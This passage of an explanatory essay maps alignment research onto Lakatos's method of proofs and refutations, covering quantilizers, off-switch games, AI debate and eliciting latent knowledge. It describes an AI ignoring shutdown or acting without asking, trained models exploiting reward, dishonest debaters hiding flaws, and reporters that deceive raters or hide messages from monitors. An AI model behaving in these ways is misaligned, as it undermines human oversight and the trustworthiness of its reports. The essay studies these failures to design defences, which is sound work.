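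Unfortunately, the bound limits good plans in the same way. If a person would think of a cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. By narrowing the claim, Taylor therefore gives up every achievement far beyond what the trusted source would usually produce, much as Beta gave up the dented octahedron.

### Conditions on the bound

The bound is useful only if the trusted source seldom does harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that we can expect this because, although teachers may forget to mention a possible failure when they write the score, they ought not to forget mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for tasks that people already do well.

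The proof also requires that c(a) is never negative. Suppose half of a person's plans do 100 units of unscored harm and the other half do 100 units of unscored good. The average harm is 0, so the formula would cap expected harm at 0, but the top-scoring plans may all be harmful. Carey shows that the guarantee holds if the unscored effects can be bad without limit but good only up to some limit. If they can be bad only up to a limit, either plain imitation or plain maximising has the better guarantee.

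MIRI notes that repeated choices are another difficulty. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses three times in a row, it can make a particular sequence of three actions a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely. A sequence that the person would follow once in a million times could become certain. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted source of whole plans.

Carey tried quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game to which the guarantee applied. Carey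 points out that the programs had to learn from recorded games and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the theorem did not strictly cover them.

### When the trusted source is an imitation

Chatbot developers use a related method. They start with a base model that imitates human text, then train it on a reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how surprising the new behaviour would be to someone who expected the old. If the base model does something once in 22,000 times and the trained system always does it, the divergence is about 10 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of at most 4.6 nats.

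*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the behaviour that is best under this rule. The probability of each answer y becomes proportional to

(probability of y under the base model) × exp(reward of y / β)

If the base model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the answer's reward. But if β is 0.1 and one answer scores one point more than another, the difference multiplies the first answer's odds relative to the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

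Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a counterexample to the hope that keeping a system close to an imitation of people keeps it close to people. A good imitation may still give some probability to things that people would never do. Suppose an administrator would never delete the backups, but the imitation has not seen this situation and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer that samples from the imitation with q = 0.001 could then delete the backups every time. If it sampled from the administrator's actual behavior instead, it would never delete them.

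Cohen and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps with this problem, even for an ideal imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that behaves like a person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns nearly the most reward. Both programs fit the past equally well, so no amount of past data can separate them. If the extra instructions took only 20 bits, the second program would keep about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent could then wait for the event and switch to the second program's behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats. As the data grow, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but the length increases extraordinarily slowly.

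They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation and a version of it trained for reward wrote the teacher's. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. When the trained model could diverge from the original by 20 nats over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Nearly all the divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. A second language model, used to compare transcripts, rated the untrained teacher better 89% of the time against the 20-nat version and 85% against the 10-nat version.

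Cohen and colleagues are careful about what they found. Their experiment confirms that training can amplify a simple behaviour, in this case silence, that the imitated people would almost never show. Silence is not a catastrophe, and the experiment does not confirm the part of the theory that says plans with nearly maximal reward are simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one of the models is right, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, and the old guarantee holds again. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. This is a further withdrawal, because the system sometimes refuses to act, but they chose it after finding the step that had failed. Nobody yet knows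 how to build such an imitator efficiently.

### Is a narrow guarantee enough?

Demski grants in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that quantilizers fail if they optimise too hard, but values them because their theory defines "too hard" and they are designed to avoid it. An impact penalty comes with no such definition, so its designers don't learn that the search was too strong for their formula until the agent finds a gap in it.

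The narrow claim is enough for some uses. A company that wants the best of a hundred ordinary bracket designs does not need one that no engineer would ever draw, and it can accept a risk of disaster a hundred times an engineer's because an engineer's risk is tiny. Cohen and colleagues likewise say their remedy would allow "decently-superhuman performance" at most.

The guarantee is less helpful against the danger that made people want it. Developers are most tempted to use a very capable AI where people's own best attempts are not good enough, and they can do so only by making q smaller. They can at least use the bound to work out how much more risk this allows, since each tenfold reduction in q allows ten times as much.

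## When do proposers turn the failed assumption into a stated condition?

When the picture frame refuted the first lemma of Cauchy's proof, Lakatos's Teacher made that lemma a condition of the theorem. Alignment researchers can use this method, called lemma-incorporation, only if a safety argument is precise enough for a critic to identify the step that failed. Few safety arguments are that precise, but two proposals are supported by theorems. One concerns a robot that lets people switch it off, and the other concerns a debate between two AI systems. In both cases, critics found assumptions that the theorem depended on, and later researchers stated them as conditions. The conditions were much more useful for debate than for the robot.

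### A robot with an off switch

An AI system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed removing this reason by making the system uncertain about its goal. In their model, a robot tries to get the best outcome for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

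Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who always decides correctly would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, where "rational" means they allow exactly the actions that are good for them. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

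The theorem openly requires a rational human, and the same paper describes a case where this condition fails. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. To see how much human error matters, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

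This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when p is greater than 0.4, and a more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot stops deferring when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10p | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10p | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 0.01 |

In each row, the limit on p equals the robot's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make.

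Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Designers could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain, which raises σ², but this would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which allows for other kinds of belief and human error, describes the same difficulty. A robot asks about everything if it is too uncertain, but has little reason to obey a person it considers irrational if it is too certain.

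### What else the robot has to get right

The proof also relies on assumptions that are easier to overlook than human rationality. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the assumption that the robot's program describes human values correctly, apart from the preferences it represents as uncertain. In the paper's example, a safe option is worth 1. A risky option is worth 2 to people with one kind of preference and −50 to people with another, and the two kinds are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to calculate 54 where the true value is −50.

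A robot with this error takes the risky option whatever the human orders, and it also ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases this does 50 units of harm, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative even if the human gives the best possible orders. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. (This works only as long as the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the button is available.)

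People want an off switch in case something else in the system goes wrong. A theorem that assumes the rest of the program is correct is therefore, in Carey's words, "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would rather have a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that works even if they have made large mistakes elsewhere.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found a different hidden lemma, that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

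| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant wants the same outcome.

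Garber and colleagues replaced the failed assumption with a weaker one, that the AI's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the situation. Under this condition, the AI can always defer without losing anything, even if neither of them knows everything. The condition suggests a remedy, letting the assistant tell the human all it has seen. In the example, the human would then run only compatible code, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant would have no reason to act alone. But a partial remedy can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases where the best AI defers less after the human learns more, and others where it defers less after it becomes able to send one more message.

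*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists further assumptions. The robot must maximise expected utility, be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, and be able to learn the human's actual preferences from the human's decision. Neth uses an example to show how easily the last assumption can fail. A robot is considering booking a hotel and thinks the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to an owner who never gives a misleading answer is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking.

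The robot is 90% sure the owner would like the hotel, but the limit is far below the 10% in the earlier table because the stakes are unequal. The robot estimates an average loss of 45 from refusing a good booking and only 5 from approving a bad one. Neth adds that such a robot may still gain by listening to its owner, since information cannot make it worse off by its own estimate. The robot might then ignore what it hears.

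Each of these conditions has an independent reason, because a careful reader could have found it in the proof, and it shows which step fails without it. Garber and colleagues' condition also keeps more content than the assumption it replaces, and it has surprising consequences for how much an AI should tell people. But satisfying the conditions may be as hard as the original problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to defer because nobody can write down human preferences correctly. Neth points out that whether the robot defers now depends on its prior, the probabilities it initially assigns to what people might want. A correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down as the preferences, so the repaired theorem applies mainly to robots whose designers have already solved much of the problem.

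### Debate and unlimited computing power

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges who won, and training rewards the winner. They conjectured that the honest side wins if both play well, even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

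The theorem behind this comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It models the judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If someone else supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. With a debate of many rounds, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

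For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks for separate counts of the primes in the lower and upper halves. The two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the debater to split it again. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses this theory to show that if a debate can settle a question at all, there is one in which the number of places the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

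The opponent in this example has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and nobody expected real AI systems to have that. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that researchers hoped trained debaters would learn compact ways to represent a problem, which would lead them to the faulty part of an argument without a complete search.

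### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as the debaters and judges, and at first they could fix problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Lakatos's Teacher had refused to defend his lemma this way, but debaters who are paid to win need a rule to stop them. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had happened since.

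They found no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but reveals nothing about its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to pass it off as prime chooses some number X and makes two claims:

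1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, other than itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But reliably choosing the right one to attack in every round would amount to factoring the number, which is far beyond an ordinary debater. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's argument, that its proof must contain an error somewhere.

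A judge might see through this example, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Barnes and Christiano had more trouble with ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs. Debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question the two researchers studied. To build one, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

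Honest arguments can look very similar. Barnes and Christiano give partial examples that have around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

In Lakatos's terms, the obfuscated argument is a global counterexample to the claim that the honest side wins. It also refutes the lemma that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the faulty step. That lemma is true of debaters with unlimited computing power, so the 2018 theorem still holds, but it no longer supports the proposal to train real AI systems through debate.

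Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could still trust two kinds of argument. The first is short enough that checking steps at random would find a single flaw. The second is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, checking a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If a false conclusion requires at least 100 flawed steps, the chance of finding a flaw in an argument with a false conclusion is at least 1 in 10. Later researchers turned both ideas into theorems.

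### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version, in which a prover states, at each step of a computation, the probability that the next bit will be a 1. If a cross-examiner accepts the estimate, the protocol draws the bit at random and moves on. If the cross-examiner disputes it, the debate stops and the judge has to settle only that estimate. The theorem has its own condition, called *K-Lipschitz*. Roughly, if the probabilities of the human judgements change slightly, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times as much.

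This repair identifies and removes the fault, but the repaired proposal claims much less. It requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that a person could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original proposal was attractive because debaters could skip almost all of this and examine only the disputed part.

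### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of repeatedly splitting an argument but changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. After the last split, a human judges a simple claim directly.

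Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice now has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her when she can't find it either.

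But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a good argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on all of them. Bob says that one of the ten is false, so the conclusion is false, and again gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, but an honest Alice can show only that each estimate is 10 percentage points too low, because his error is spread across all ten.

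Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's assumed truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all of which must be true | Any 1 of the 10 being false | 10 |
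| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | 17 of the 66 being flawed | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | Any 1 of the 50 being flawed | 50 |

The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob keeps giving false estimates, they eventually conflict either with his own later estimates or with the human's judgement. Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

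An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake and corrected the definition. The condition meant to repair the argument therefore needed a repair itself, as happened in *Proofs and Refutations* when Alpha hastily redefined "simply connected" and excluded the tetrahedron.

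### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers honest and dishonest provers separately. Let d be the number of levels in the debate. If Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and her way of splitting the problem is stable, honesty earns her an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

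(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as we like if Bob uses enough computing power. Alice therefore earns most by being right. If the conditions hold on almost all questions, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium produces a prover that is right on almost all of them.

The limit on Alice's reward doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument cannot help her profit from lying. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct arguments. This loses content, much as Seidel's condition of uniform convergence excluded some series with continuous sums. The rejected arguments include most mathematical proofs, because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for questions that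 rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The theorem avoids obfuscation partly by excluding arguments in which a single flaw would matter. Bob's strategy can also require computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and nobody could run the procedure that constructs it because that requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a strategy.

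### Is stability more than a patch?

Stability is probably not just something this protocol happened to need. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their simpler protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to examine further.

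In the example of 66 supporting studies out of 99, suppose most of the studies are actually not supportive. At least 17 of Alice's 66 claims must then be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random. If every level of the argument is like this, he will pick a false claim at each of five levels about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. This protocol also has a stronger guarantee. With enough repetitions, it works on each individual question instead of only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does.

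Li and colleagues then prove a limit on protocols that use no information about how human judgements are structured. If the best way to split a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, no such protocol can reliably find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^d questions to human judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had asked whether the stability condition was necessary. This result largely answers them, because any such protocol must ask human judges many questions to check an unstable argument.

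Stability also turned out to be the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity complexity theorists had already defined for other purposes. It has a counterpart in work where a single AI proves its answer to a verifier, without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops this approach for computations that rely on human judgement. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition in one of these single-AI results is a special case of bounded sensitivity. Stability has therefore passed the test of new consequences unusually quickly.

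The condition also does well on the other tests. Barnes and Christiano had singled out robust arguments years before anyone had a protocol to defend, so the condition had an independent reason behind it. It is also tied to a specific step, the comparison between Bob's estimates at one level and the next, which fails without it.

### From the theorem to a real AI system

A developer who relied on debate would have to show that real training and real arguments satisfy the conditions. AISI researchers tried to set out the whole case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They still found the exercise useful because it showed them what research was missing and became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more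 generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers mostly use them to justify a system after developers have built it.

There is little evidence about the conditions themselves. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that give some evidence that debate helps limited AI judges check other models' answers. These experiments predate the stability condition, so they were not designed to measure how often arguments about real questions are stable. Li and colleagues also mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Proofs are usually unstable, in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not explain any success this training has had.

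Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the prover cannot find stable arguments it can defend, its average reward should stay below a known threshold. Developers could then observe a failure of the conditions during training, provided that Bob is playing well.

### Conditions that someone can check

Adding a strong enough condition can make any failed proposal true. "This method is safe if the resulting AI is aligned" has no counterexamples, but it is as empty as Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron. A condition is useful if people can check whether it holds, or make it hold, without first solving the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

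Stability largely meets this standard. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can show that an argument is too sensitive by using only Alice's own list of claims and the agreed rule for combining them. He doesn't have to know which claims are true. When 50 studies out of 99 support a drug, anyone can see that one mistake would reverse the result. (People still have to agree that a majority of studies should settle the matter, and the theorem cannot help them with that.)

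The conditions for the off switch vary more in how far designers can check or meet them. Designers can get the AI to share more information, for example by making it report what it has observed. They may be able to measure how often people press the switch by mistake. But they cannot check whether the robot has the right beliefs about human preferences without knowing a great deal about those preferences, knowledge they lacked to begin with.

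Debate has a similar weak point. Every theorem about it assumes that the human answers the final, simple questions correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. This is still a weaker assumption than that people can judge the original question. For example, it is easier to check which version of a software library a company uses than to review its whole program. How much weaker the assumption is depends on whether hard questions break down into simple ones that people answer reliably. Nobody has shown that they do for moral and political questions, where people may share the same mistake at every level.

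## When do proposers drop the proposal and study the counterexample instead?

Lakatos's Teacher objected to Gamma's surrender because it would throw away what the class could learn from the failed proof. Researchers can avoid that loss by dropping a proposal and studying why the counterexample is so hard to get rid of. Alignment researchers have done this with two problems: how to get an AI to report what it knows, and how to build a capable AI that lets people switch it off.

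### A diamond and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) retell Christiano's camera story with a vault. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery that people don't know how to operate. As before, the AI looks for plans whose predicted videos people will rate highly, and people would rate a video of a convincing fake as highly as one of the real diamond. The part of the AI that predicts the video is called the *predictor*.

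If the predictor calculates that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, it must somehow represent the fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. With an honest reporter, the raters could reject a bad plan without understanding how it works. The problem of training an honest reporter is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

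Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious training method, which is to train on cases where people are sure what happened and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder ones. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

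| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Raters can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters give the same answers there. If raters mislabel an easy case, training even favours the human simulator, because that reporter copies their mistakes.

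The human simulator is a global counterexample to the claim that this method always produces an honest reporter. It also refutes the lemma that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will answer hard ones honestly.

### Better data and better penalties

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every plausible case, so they could not respond to counterexamples by exception-barring. A reporter that is honest except when people can be fooled would fail exactly when they needed it. They instead changed the training method several times.

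Their first revision was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

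However, a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. In training, it would do as well as the translator, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. This revision resembles Beta's piecemeal exclusion because it rules out one bad reporter but not a slightly better-informed one.

The next revisions used AI assistants to improve the human labels, but as in the camera story, the assistants may be unable to work out everything the predictor knows with a reasonable amount of compute. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train.

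The researchers then stopped trying to separate the reporters by their answers and looked for differences in how the reporters work. This is closer to how Lakatos's class replaced a refuted lemma with a better one. The fault was that nothing in the training favoured the translator, and each new penalty was meant to correct that.

One such penalty was for complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only needs a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the function that computes how many people are in the room from them may be very complicated. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two.

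Another idea was to penalise reporters for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates the theft before the video, so the translator could use the earlier stages, but the simulator would need the later ones.

In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor cannot yet predict whether the thief will take the diamond, but it can already predict that people will believe it is safe. A dishonest reporter can therefore answer "It is there" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, which often lets it finish before the translator.

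Christiano and colleagues also suggested comparing a reporter's answers across many similar situations, because a human simulator might report tampering in one situation and deny it in a nearly identical one. They suspected that a reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest, but called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

The ELK researchers first thought the hard part was finding any training score that favoured the translator. By the end, several of their penalties favoured it in the simplest cases, and the remaining counterexamples arose only in special circumstances. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

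### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to try. Under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could qualify without solving the problem, as long as it handled every counterexample already on ARC's list, so that a critic would have to assume something new to break it.

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in early 2022. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It described a counterexample to each family of prize-winning proposals.

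The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, in the hope that true answers would be the most useful. ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that hides messages to the second AI in the wording of its answers. Such a channel is almost always available, so ARC gave only an honourable mention to proposals that this counterexample defeated.

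Other entrants closed the channel by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter could then hide its messages in its choice of facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because it considered it a substantial extra assumption that the reporter could do this, since such messages might be too hard to compute in practice.

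Another group of entrants wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. They reasoned that if the first reporter is honest, a small update should keep the next one honest. According to ARC, many machine learning researchers share this optimism. The counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second, very different way of modelling the world. An honest reporter would have to learn all at once how to translate the new model into human terms, and it might be easier to add a human simulator instead. The reporter would then be honest or dishonest about a fact depending on how the predictor stored it.

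These counterexamples all assume that simulating a person can be much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. A proposer could respond by claiming only that a method works whenever translation is easier. This would be lemma-incorporation, and it would rescue several proposals at once. But nobody knows how to check that condition for a real predictor, so for now it would give developers little assurance.

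### From the diamond to rare catastrophes

After the prize, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted its attention from the reporter to the predictor and looked for a way to explain why a network produces a given output. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this approach as combining the study of networks' inner workings with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves correctly.

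ARC thinks that proof is too strict a standard for neural networks, so it wants *heuristic arguments*, which may treat events as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC called the task of making this presumption of independence precise central to its approach to ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why it would be useful. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together, and each holds once in a million cases. If its structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

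10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating each condition separately takes about three million random trials, but someone who simply waited for a catastrophe would need about 10¹⁸.

ARC hoped to apply such arguments in two ways. The first is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which ARC's Mark Xu discussed on AXRP in 2023. In the vault example, the camera shows a diamond during training because the diamond is there and the camera works. If a new plan produced the same video for another reason, that explanation would no longer fit, and the system could raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of that trick. But in 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that the work was mostly on hold.

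The second application is low probability estimation, estimating how often a network does something too rare to show up in tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried this on small language models with one to four layers. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that ARC's method beat plain random sampling but not methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. ARC continued anyway because such searches fail in some theoretical cases. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, describes how the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

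That work rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling could in the same time. The algorithm must work from the network's structure and can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-digit strings of 0s and 1s, of which there are about a million, and outputs 1 on each of 100 random strings. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. If the only argument found so far gives an average of 0, ARC's algorithm would estimate about 0.0001, because the tests don't change its estimate for the other strings. That much caution is sensible if the network might behave well only in tests.

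The first statement of the principle was as empty as Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron, because the "explanation" could just contain the right answer. ARC now requires one explanation to work on average for many randomly chosen questions about the network, which addresses that fault and gives the conjecture content again.

By 2026 ARC could estimate the average output of certain networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling, and had started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms. But networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they contain no knowledge to elicit. Lakatos's complaint about Carnap and the urn, that the original problem had dropped out of sight, could apply here.

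ARC wants to use better estimates to train AI systems away from rare catastrophes, and it is starting with random networks because they are the easiest case. Christiano also still expects explanations to help with ELK, but writes in *returning to arc* that ARC has not spent much time on this recently. One participant in a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the step to trained networks will work. They argue that ordinary training is good enough at selecting which facts are worth learning, but an explanation would have to do the same and also reliably cover any scheming.

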